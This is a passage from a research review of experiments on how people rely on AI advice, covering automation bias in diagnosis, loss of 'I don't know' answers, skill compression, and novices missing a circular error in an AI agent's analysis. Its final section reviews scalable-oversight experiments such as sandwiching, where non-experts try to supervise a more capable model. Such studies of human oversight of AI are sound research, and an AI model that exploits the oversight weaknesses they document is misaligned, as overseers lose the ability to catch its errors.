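The gap between the public and doctors appears to be wider. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. The explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students, who have clinical knowledge but little practice, deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

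However, a language model's mistakes can mislead doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

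Doctors given error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given some flawed ones. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the second group got about 62% of those right, so in most of them the doctors either resisted the flawed recommendation or never saw it. Because both groups had ChatGPT and the training, the trial can't show whether flawed recommendations are worse than none, or whether the training helped.

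### Giving up "I don't know"

Most advice experiments require participants to answer, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let them decline. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that a language model would probably make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. For instance, it said that a character in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway* drives a Fiat 500, when the car is a Toyota Aygo. Three stronger models also got that question wrong but often answered the others correctly. The experiments therefore measure how people react to wrong answers, and provide little evidence of how often a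 current assistant gives them.

In Study 1a, participants could send each question to the live model. In Studies 1b, 2 and 3, they could click to see one of three recorded answers from the model, and in Study 4 the answer appeared without a click. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the table, "declined" includes blank responses as well as "I don't know". Studies 1a and 1b did not report correct answers.

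| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

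The drop in correct answers is more worrying than the drop in "I don't know" answers, which is not a fault in itself because people who receive information have less reason to decline. Correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across the unpaid groups, so some people must have given up answers that they would have got right. Among unpaid participants in Study 3, wrong answers rose from about 40% of all questions to 87%.

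Participants also became much more confident. In the unpaid groups of Study 2, average confidence without AI was 29.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, close to the 28% of questions that participants answered correctly. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 while the share of correct answers fell to 10%.

Payment made people somewhat more careful. It reduced requests for advice from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six questions in Study 2, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3. Among participants with AI, correct answers rose by 5 to 7 percentage points in all three studies. Payment also made them more likely to decline in Studies 3 and 4, but only 7% or 8% did, compared with about 40% of paid participants without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but they did not find this in any of the three studies. Wrong answers were still expensive for participants with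 AI. Based on the Study 3 averages, the payment rule would cost them about 36 cents each over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for participants without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that accepting the advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. Guo and colleagues' objection to judging reliance item by item applies here. Participants never learned which model they were using, and someone who has found chatbots reliable on factual questions had a reason to trust this one. Abandoning correct answers is harder to defend, but average confidence was about 30 out of 100, so many participants were probably unsure of those answers.

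### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used an assistant that was right about half the time, so their results cover both good and bad advice. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

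Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. Study 1 assigned 121 people to work alone and 238 to work with access to the chatbot. Those with access opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot, when they consulted it | 92.7% | 79.8% |
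| Correct answers, including puzzles where they did not consult it | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People working alone got 45.8% right. Correct advice therefore raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 14. If correct and wrong advice were equally common, participants with the chatbot would average 51%, still higher than people working alone. At these rates, the chatbot would need to be right only 36% of the time to raise overall accuracy.

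Participants showed some judgment, overriding 20.2% of the wrong answers they saw and 7.3% of the right ones, a ratio of 2.8 to 1. That ratio is high enough to do better than accepting every answer when the assistant is right half the time, but a person needs a ratio of 5.7 to 1 when it is right 85% of the time. The chatbot raised participants' average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong advice.

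Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. In their pooled experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer as their own in 73.2% of cases, rejected it and found the right answer in 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%. Shaw and Nave counted every accepted wrong answer as surrender, even if the person had worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, so the 73.2% measures acceptance of wrong answers and only suggests a lack of scrutiny. People who trusted AI more accepted wrong answers more often. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, accepted them less often.

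Study 2 gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the one puzzle each person attempted without the chatbot, the limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). But rejecting the advice helped less under the limit, because people had little time to work out a better answer. Across the pooled experiments, people under time pressure answered correctly in only 6.2% of encounters with wrong advice.

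In Study 3, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They overrode 42.3% of wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right advice. Shaw and Nave take this to mean that incentives and feedback partly solve the problem of deferring to wrong advice, but the result is less encouraging when compared with unaided accuracy.

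| | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who received both did better than the control group, but they still scored 19 points below their unaided accuracy, compared with 12 points below for the control group. The incentives did not reduce over-reliance as Jain and colleagues define it. The unaided figures are less certain than the others because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. The experiment also combined payment with feedback, so their effects can't be separated. Feedback could have changed behaviour just because people learned from it that this chatbot was often wrong.

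### What planted errors can measure

Experiments that plant errors in an assistant's answers show what people do when the assistant is wrong. Ordinary use rarely reveals this because nobody knows at the time which answers are wrong. However, these experiments estimate only the share of errors that people accept, and they do so under unusual conditions. How many errors people accept at work also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If it errs on 5% of items and people accept 80% of those errors, 4 items in 100 will end up wrong for this reason.

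How often people accept a wrong answer may depend on how often the assistant errs. The advice was wrong in 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' main set, about half of Shaw and Nave's puzzles and nearly all of Marcoccia and colleagues' questions. People whose assistant errs once in 20 items have less reason to check it, and might accept more of its errors than laboratory participants do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying Dratsch and colleagues' figures to practice, partly because the "AI" was a simulation that the radiologists believed was a new product. Results also vary between similar tasks. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which radiologists who saw deliberately wrong advice before forming their own opinion followed it in 36% of cases.

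The type of error also affects how often people accept it. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave wrong answers that many people find tempting anyway, and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Some of those who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have made the same mistake without it, so the 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm than the 79.8% who agreed with its wrong answers.

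Studies of ordinary use can fail to show how often people catch a machine's mistakes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot in real consultations and compared notes written by doctors with and without its help. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's text wholesale. The comparison did not measure how many of the chatbot's mistakes they would have caught.

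### Under-use and over-acceptance

Yaniv's students moved only about a quarter of the way toward advice, while Marcoccia and colleagues' participants gave up correct answers for wrong ones. These results are compatible because the same people can ignore good advice and accept bad advice. Shaw and Nave's participants missed 29% of the puzzles on which the chatbot would have given the right answer. The rates in Study 1 imply that about 25 of those 29 percentage points came from puzzles on which they never consulted it. Even Dratsch and colleagues' inexperienced radiologists rejected a fifth of the correct suggestions. If people can't tell good advice from bad, they will make both mistakes, but researchers will mostly observe under-use when the advice is good and over-acceptance when it contains planted errors.

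People also accepted far more advice in some experiments than in others, regardless of its quality. One likely reason is that some had more information of their own. Most people know little about the colour of a cartoon turtle, so they had good reason to rely on an adviser. Yaniv's less knowledgeable participants gave advice more weight, as did the less experienced readers in the medical studies. But researchers have tested this explanation only by comparing people who already differed in knowledge, and such people differ in other ways too. In the aneurysm study, for example, beginners who were as accurate as veterans on their own still deferred more often. People also misjudge what they know. Agarwal and colleagues found that amateurs relied too heavily on their own information.

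How hard an answer is to check may also matter. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an AI's output gets harder to verify. This is a correlation, and the experiments here test the idea only indirectly. Payment gave people more reason to think, and they overrode more wrong advice. A time limit made thinking harder but hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice. The difficulty of checking can't be the whole explanation, because anyone can check a bat-and-ball answer with one addition, and Shaw and Nave's participants still followed most of the wrong answers they saw. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone checked the film answers elsewhere.

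The two kinds of experiment also differ in when participants see the advice. Yaniv's students wrote down an estimate before they saw any, whereas Marcoccia and colleagues' participants could read the AI's answer before committing to one. Researchers tested the effect of this order directly in the skin-diagnosis experiment that Columbia DBMI describes. People, even physicians, deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first.

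Marcoccia and colleagues think instead that a fluent answer makes people feel they know enough to respond, but this is their interpretation of the data and they did not test it. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether fluent language increases automation bias. The skin-diagnosis experiment comes closest, because explanations in plain language made lay people more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right. But an explanation adds reasons as well as fluency, and Zhang's students gave ChatGPT's advice no more weight when it came with a written justification. Fluency can't be necessary for people to accept a wrong answer, since Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists followed advice that was only a category on a scale. A direct test would give people the same wrong answer, with the same reasons, in polished and in clumsy prose.

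## When AI narrows the gap between novices and experts, has the novices' judgment improved?

In the medical experiments, wrong suggestions most easily misled the least experienced readers. Studies of people at work seem more encouraging, because AI often helps the weakest workers most. This can narrow the performance gap between weaker and stronger workers when both use AI, an effect called skill compression. But the gap would also close if novices simply handed in the AI's work, so a developer that pays novice raters can't conclude from skill compression alone that a novice with an assistant could replace an expert.

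### The evidence for skill compression

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT. It saved them time and raised the quality of their work by about 0.45 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person above roughly two thirds of their peers. The weaker writers gained most, largely because ChatGPT replaced effort rather than complementing their skill.

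Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. The workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled workers improved by 30% or more, while the most experienced hardly changed. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of what people keep after working with AI, adds that the quality of the most skilled workers' service fell slightly. The assistant had learned from the writing of the company's top performers, so it gave newcomers a version of what the best workers already did.

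Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that GPT-4 handled well, consultants who had performed below average beforehand improved by about 43%, and the others by 17%. But on a task that was too hard for the model, consultants who used it did worse than those who worked without it.

AI does not always narrow the gap. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) lists several exceptions. Among more than 160,000 software developers, the productivity gains went mainly to experienced developers. In Kenya, an AI adviser for small businesses had no clear effect on average profits, but it raised profits for entrepreneurs who had been doing well and lowered them for those who had been doing badly. One possible reason is that an entrepreneur has to decide which advice to act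 on, whereas someone with a writing task can submit what the AI wrote.

### Three tests of improvement

Copying alone can produce skill compression. Suppose a weaker worker's own work scores *L*, a stronger worker's scores *H*, and the AI's scores *m*, which is higher than both. If each worker hands in the AI's work on a share *d* of tasks and their own on the rest, then

gap with AI = (1 − *d*) × (*H* − *L*).

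If a weaker and a stronger worker both copy the AI on three quarters of their tasks, the gap between them shrinks by three quarters. The weaker worker also gains more, because *m* − *L* (the AI's quality minus the weaker worker's) is larger than *m* − *H* (the AI's quality minus the stronger worker's). These are the two main findings of studies in which AI narrowed the gap, and both would appear even if nobody had learned or checked anything.

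Researchers can look for a real improvement in three ways.

- They can take the AI away. Workers who have learned something should keep part of their gain. This tests learning more than evaluation, since a rater might check every verdict with the help of the assistant's sources and still do no better once the sources are gone.
- They can compare the assisted person's score with the deference benchmark, which is what the AI scores alone.
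- They can look at the cases where the AI errs, because copying fails there.

### A business problem with and without AI

Cruces and colleagues used the first test with 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, in late 2025. They compared the 520 who had at most a high-school diploma or less than half of a further degree with the 654 who had more education. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a business, such as a cafeteria, and a short report with text, a figure and a table. They had to reply with a diagnosis and a proposed solution. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1 that already had the report.

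Immediately afterwards, everyone worked without AI to explain the root cause of the same problem in their own words and answer two multiple-choice questions about it. An AI model graded the written answers. Two economics students also marked a tenth of the replies without knowing who had used the assistant, and the model's task scores correlated above 0.9 with theirs.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
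|---|---|---|---|
| Email task, without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Email task, with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Follow-up, after working without AI | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Follow-up, after working with AI | 0.171 | 0.371 | 0.200 |

The scores are in standard deviations, with the less educated group without AI set at 0 on each scale. On the email task, AI closed about three quarters of the gap. Less educated people with AI also did far better than more educated people without it.

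Once the assistant was gone, a gap of 0.200 SD between more and less educated participants returned. The follow-up gap among people who never had AI was 0.300 SD, and the difference could be due to chance. The 0.548 SD gap is not comparable because it comes from a different task. Less educated participants kept part of their gain, scoring 0.171 SD higher on the follow-up than similar people who had worked without AI. More educated participants scored 0.071 SD higher, which was not statistically significant.

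Cruces and colleagues conclude that the gains did not come purely from delegation, and their strongest evidence concerns effort. They grouped the 562 participants who had AI by how much of the task each asked the assistant to help with and how long each spent on it.

| Help from AI | Time on the task | Email task | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Longer | 1.878 | 0.732 |
| More | Shorter | 1.972 | 0.065 |
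| Less | Longer | 0.926 | 0.490 |
| Less | Shorter | 0.554 | −0.154 |

People who asked for a lot of help wrote equally good emails whether they worked quickly or slowly. On the follow-up, the slow workers scored 0.732 and the fast workers scored 0.065, about the same as people who never had AI. So people can use an assistant heavily and still understand the answer, but a good email does not show that its writer understood it. Between a fifth and a quarter of the participants with AI asked for a lot of help and worked quickly. Participants chose how long to spend, so more capable or more interested people may have worked more slowly, although the pattern held after the researchers adjusted for education, age and work experience.

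Based on the chat logs, 64% of participants who used the assistant pasted its full text into the reply they submitted, and another 34% used part of it. Less educated participants were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the full text, while more educated participants gave the assistant more detailed instructions and more often mixed its text with their own.

The follow-up is also a limited test of judgment because it covered a problem that participants had just worked on, so someone who had read the assistant's diagnosis could repeat it. Answers improved on the question about the root cause but not on the multiple-choice questions. Cruces and colleagues avoid the word "learning" for this reason and write of gains that "carry over". The follow-up provides good evidence that many people took in what the assistant wrote, but it did not test whether they would have noticed a wrong diagnosis.

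### After longer use

Other studies that took the AI away had mixed results. Riva and colleagues describe a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, in which unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48% but lowered later exam results by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the harm. In another experiment, 52 software developers learned a new programming library, and those with AI help then scored about 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for the rest. But the customer-support workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study kept part of their productivity gain when the assistant was down, so some had apparently learned its methods.

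Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, measured how far assisted performance misleads an observer. They had 124 people solve logic puzzles without AI, then for 20 minutes during which some could buy AI hints, and then without AI again. Their predictions of each person's final speed, based on the middle stage, were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for those who had not. The hints were always correct, so the experiment tested puzzle-solving skill but not the ability to catch errors. The randomised comparison also gave weaker results than the comparison based on who chose to use AI. Final accuracy was about the same in all groups, though people who had been offered cheap hints were slower.

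The longest of these experiments also comes closest to a rater's work. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American law firms for three months. They randomly assigned 90 to use an AI writing tool and 43 to continue without it. Park (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean account of the paper, describes three assessments. The lawyers drafted part of a patent application after about 10 days and another after about 90, with the AI group using the tool both times. Finally, everyone corrected a flawed application without AI.

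As usual, AI narrowed the gap in draft quality between less and more experienced lawyers. Lawyers with AI wrote better drafts, by 0.34 SD at the first assessment and 0.38 SD at the second, and lawyers with less than seven years' experience improved most. Lawyers from another firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI.

The correction task had a different result. Lawyers had to fix an AI-written application with many errors of substance and style, and list its strengths and weaknesses. Patent lawyers look for phrases that could ruin a patent in court, such as calling a feature "essential", which can needlessly narrow the legal protection. Senior lawyers who had used AI for three months scored 0.45 SD higher than senior lawyers who had not. Junior lawyers, who had improved most with the tool, showed no average gain in finding and fixing errors. This may be because three months of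 correcting AI drafts is good practice for people who already know what to look for.

The result for junior lawyers is weak, however. Only 24 of them completed the correction task, 17 who had worked with AI and 7 who had not. With groups this small, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.45 SD, so the study could easily have missed a true gain as large as the senior lawyers'. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that junior lawyers' scores split into more high and more low ones, which is also hard to establish with so few people. Autor (2025), in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, registered a plan for up to 350 participants. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, 91 of the 133 lawyers completed every stage. Google paid for the study and supplied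 the tool, and the firms all did patent work for Google.

In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*, Autor drew on the experiment to warn young professionals about an "illusion of competence". The data support a narrower conclusion, that a junior lawyer's AI-assisted draft does not show how well that lawyer can review such a draft.

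### A finished notebook with a hidden error

In October 2026, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues reported in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* what happens when an AI's default answer contains an error. They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company work on a data-science problem from a real job assessment. Participants had 30 minutes and could use an AI agent, a system that writes and runs code over many steps. The researchers classed 8 as experts and 12 as novices, based on how participants rated their own data-science experience.

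The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as stated in the instructions, so participants had to construct a substitute. Without human guidance, the agent built the substitute from the same measurements that it then used to make predictions. This is like defining a leaver as anyone who sends few emails, then predicting leavers from the number of emails they send. The model appears to be more than 90% accurate, but that figure does not measure how well it predicts who will actually leave.

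| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ran the code and showed example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Validity of the analysis | 59% | 50% |
| Understanding of their own work | 51% | 22% |
| Models containing the circular error | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Novices produced more complete work, but on average they understood less than half as much of their own work as the experts did. Only 1 of the 10 novices Ma and colleagues could assess could explain what information their model used, compared with 4 of 7 experts. None of the 11 people whose models contained the circular error noticed it. The only two participants who noticed or deliberately avoided it were experienced data scientists.

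Expertise helped only when people used it. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding, including one who handed the work to several AI agents and ran out of time to review the result. Participants who made more of the decisions themselves understood more but finished less. In half an hour, a novice who wanted to understand the analysis had little chance of completing it. One designer, for example, spent the session asking sensible questions and submitted almost nothing.

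Reading the agent's output did not ensure a valid analysis. Two novices who worked through its text still produced analyses with validity scores of only 38%, and one of them said while reading that she could not really pick out issues. Two others asked the AI to review its own work and submitted complete notebooks, but neither found the circular error. Novices also tended to overstate their involvement. Seven of the 12 had said they would stay more involved than they did, and none had said they would be less involved, although they were describing their usual work and not an unfamiliar task.

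Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses, because 20 people from one company are too few for firm conclusions. All participants had the agent for the main task, so the study cannot show whether novices would have understood more without it. The error rates, 67% for experts and 78% for novices, differ by about one person.

### Assisted workers and the AI alone

An assisted worker can improve greatly and still do worse than the AI would have done alone, as Recchia and colleagues' participants did. This seems to be common. Riva and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were largest in tasks that required a decision, as rating does. Combining the two tended to help when the person was already better than the AI, which a novice rater usually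 isn't.

The review also describes an evaluation that paired professionals with AI agents on tasks from their occupations. Workers in the top quarter beat the agent working alone in 74% of comparisons, while those in the bottom quarter did so in only 27%. So the workers who gain most from AI may also add the least to it. But part of this contrast comes from the method, because the researchers estimated each worker's skill from the same results, so a few bad sessions would be enough to put a worker in the bottom quarter.

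### Producing answers and judging them

Most of this research measures what people produce, such as an essay, a reply to a customer or a draft patent. A rater only judges work, and skill in one does not guarantee skill in the other. Rating may be easier than producing, since someone who could never write a proof may be able to follow one line by line. But an AI's analysis can also look finished and still have a flaw in a step the reader doesn't know to examine, as in Ma and colleagues' study.

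Their participants also reviewed a flawed notebook without AI. Most of the errors stated openly in the text were caught by more than half of them. For instance, 70% objected to an analysis that left out everyone who had not adopted the tool it was meant to study. Almost nobody caught errors that required comparing a claim with the evidence for it. None of the 20 participants noticed that the text explained what a negative correlation would mean when the results showed correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero. Raters who only read an AI's conclusions would miss errors of this kind whether or not they had an assistant.

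Long use of an assistant may also weaken even specialists' ability to find problems without it. Riva and colleagues cite a study of colonoscopies at several centres where doctors had begun to use a system that highlights possible growths. In examinations without the system, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so something other than the system may have caused the drop.

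In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were only 2.6 percentage points more accurate than inexperienced ones when the suggested rating was right, but 25.7 points more accurate when it was wrong. The overall gap depends on how often the suggestions are right. If 70% were right, as in the main part of the experiment, the two groups would differ by about 9.5 points. If 95% were right, and both groups treated right and wrong suggestions as before, they would differ by only 3.8. The inexperienced radiologists would seem to have nearly caught up, although they would be no better at rejecting a wrong suggestion.

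## Did the first AI-assisted oversight experiments show judgment or selective deference?

In a 2022 experiment, people without special training outscored the AI model they were chatting with by about ten percentage points, so they cannot have copied its every answer. The researchers saw this as an encouraging sign for scalable oversight. A later reanalysis suggested that people might have made much of this gain by answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest.

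### Sandwiching

Sandwiching, the design that Bridgers's team uses for fact-checking, tests an oversight method on a task that a model does better than one group of people and worse than another. The design had only been proposed until Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used it in an experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*.

The less capable group, the non-experts, try to get good results from the model. They can question or retrain it, but they can't ask the experts for help or read anything the experts have written. The experts only grade the results at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman model, except that the experts can tell them afterwards where they went wrong.

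Medical advice is one example. A large language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. People without medical training could try to get only sound advice from it, perhaps by accepting only the answers it gives consistently. Doctors would then review the advice. If it was poor, the researchers would revise the method and try again until it was reliable enough to use without the doctors.

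### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, simplified the design. Their non-experts could only chat with the model, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The model was a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful. The non-experts used it to help answer two sets of four-choice questions.

- **MMLU** consists of exam questions at high-school, university and professional level, many of which need specialist knowledge.
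- **QuALITY** tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Reading one takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five, so they had to rely on the model to find what they needed.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it, and learned the correct answer after every question.

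| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These figures come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues dropped one person from each group who scored far above the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Those two outperformed the model, so they were not the non-experts that sandwiching requires. But excluding them also made it harder to observe cases where the model fails to help.

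Bowman and colleagues attributed much of the gain to the way participants questioned the model. On MMLU, people asked for facts and definitions before asking the question itself. They also reset the conversation and asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, to see whether the model's answers were consistent. One participant wrote that using several strategies "gave a natural way to cross-examine the assistant's answers". On QuALITY, people asked for quotations and then searched the story for them.

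Cross-examination did not always work. One participant had to identify which style of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 experiment, and used the recommended technique of asking true-or-false questions in fresh conversations. The model answered that the group with a democratic leader was the most productive, and in the next conversation it answered that authoritarian leadership had not produced the most work. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian". The model did contradict itself, ranking authoritarian leadership in the middle and later last, but it never ranked it first.

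Participants also became more confident with the model. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly above their 75% accuracy. Bowman and colleagues concluded that plain conversation was not reliable enough for high-stakes use, partly because people sometimes accepted false claims they could not check.

### Answering when you know and copying when you don't

Recchia and colleagues analyzed the transcripts of these conversations. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages, and it was lower when they reset the conversation at least once, although resetting was part of the cross-examination technique. Bowman's team had also repeated the experiment with a stronger model,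 and the gap was larger there, with an average of 3.6 messages for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain may come from people answering when they know and deferring to the model when they don't, which works without checking its answers. Suppose Clara faces 100 true-or-false questions. She knows the answers to 30 and guesses on the other 70, so she gets about 65 right alone. A model gets 70% right, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. If Clara answers her 30 and copies the model on the rest, she scores 30 + 49 = 79, which is better than either of them alone.

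In general, if a person knows a share *k* of the answers and the model is right on a share *p* of all questions, then

accuracy with the rule = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *p*,

which exceeds the model's accuracy by *k* × (1 − *p*). This is the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong, so it shrinks as the model improves.

| Model alone | Clara with the rule | Clara's advantage over the model |
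|---|---|---|
| 70% | 79% | 9 points |
| 90% | 93% | 3 points |
| 98% | 98.6% | 0.6 points |

The table favors Clara because it is based on the assumption that better models still make 30% of their mistakes on questions she can answer. If models learn common facts before obscure ones, her advantage will disappear sooner. However good the model is, she never catches an error on the 70 questions she doesn't know, which are the ones that matter for scalable oversight.

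A rough calculation shows that the rule could account for the whole gain on MMLU. A person who either knows the answer or picks one of four options at random would need to know about 43% of the answers to score 57.2%. If that person instead copied the model, which was also 57.2% accurate, on the rest, they would score 75.6%. Bowman's participants scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too, and people could have got better answers out of the model by prompting it well.

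But the transcripts do not prove that people followed the rule. People ask more about difficult questions, so accuracy would fall with the length of the conversation even if every extra message helped. Copying the model's answer takes only one message, but participants sent almost five on average. Some of them were probably trying to evaluate what the model told them, though the numbers do not measure how often they succeeded.

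The QuALITY results are better evidence of evaluation. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on QuALITY. They point out that the rule would have been of little use, because nobody had time to read the whole story. The calculation that matches the MMLU score gives 72% for QuALITY, about five points below the participants' accuracy. Voting also raised accuracy from 76.8% to 86.0%, compared with a gain of less than three points on MMLU. If everyone had copied the same answers from the model, voting would have changed nothing. Participants may have received different answers in their separate conversations, but they could also check those answers against the story, which was on the screen.

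### Questions that novices can't answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people knew too little for the rule to help much. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each person four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered, chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. They could not use the internet. In the instructions, the researchers warned them that the model was usually but not always right, and recommended the cross-examination techniques from the 2022 experiment.

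The researchers had put every question to the model in advance and arranged for its answer to be right on exactly three of each participant's four questions. They predicted that people with access to the model would outscore it, but participants scored 71% and the model scored 75%. Their unaided score of 55% implies that they knew about 10% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they had answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others, they would have scored 77.5%. They scored lower because they rejected too many of the model's correct answers.

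The model's guess was therefore wrong on 192 questions in all, and participants answered 72 of them correctly, an apparent override rate of 37.5%. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to find out how participants had reached the right answer.

| What happened in the conversation | Number |
|---|---|
| The participant drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both | 40 |
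| The model supported the right answer this time | 20 |
| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The participant apparently entered the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |
| The participant broke the rules and asked an outside source | 1 |

Only the 40 conversations in the first row show people reaching the right answer by probing the model. That is 21% of the 192 questions, a little over half the apparent rate. The true rate may be slightly higher, because the model may also have supported the right answer in some of the other 120 conversations, and those would not count as missed errors.

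The overall score of 71% implies that participants got about 473 of the 576 other questions right, so they failed to follow a correct guess about 18% of the time. This includes people who ended up exactly undecided, whom the researchers counted as wrong. Participants therefore departed from wrong guesses about twice as often as from right ones. Because the model was right three times in four, they needed to depart from wrong guesses more than three times as often as from right ones to score higher than they would have by copying it. They gained 72 answers by departing from the model and lost about 103.

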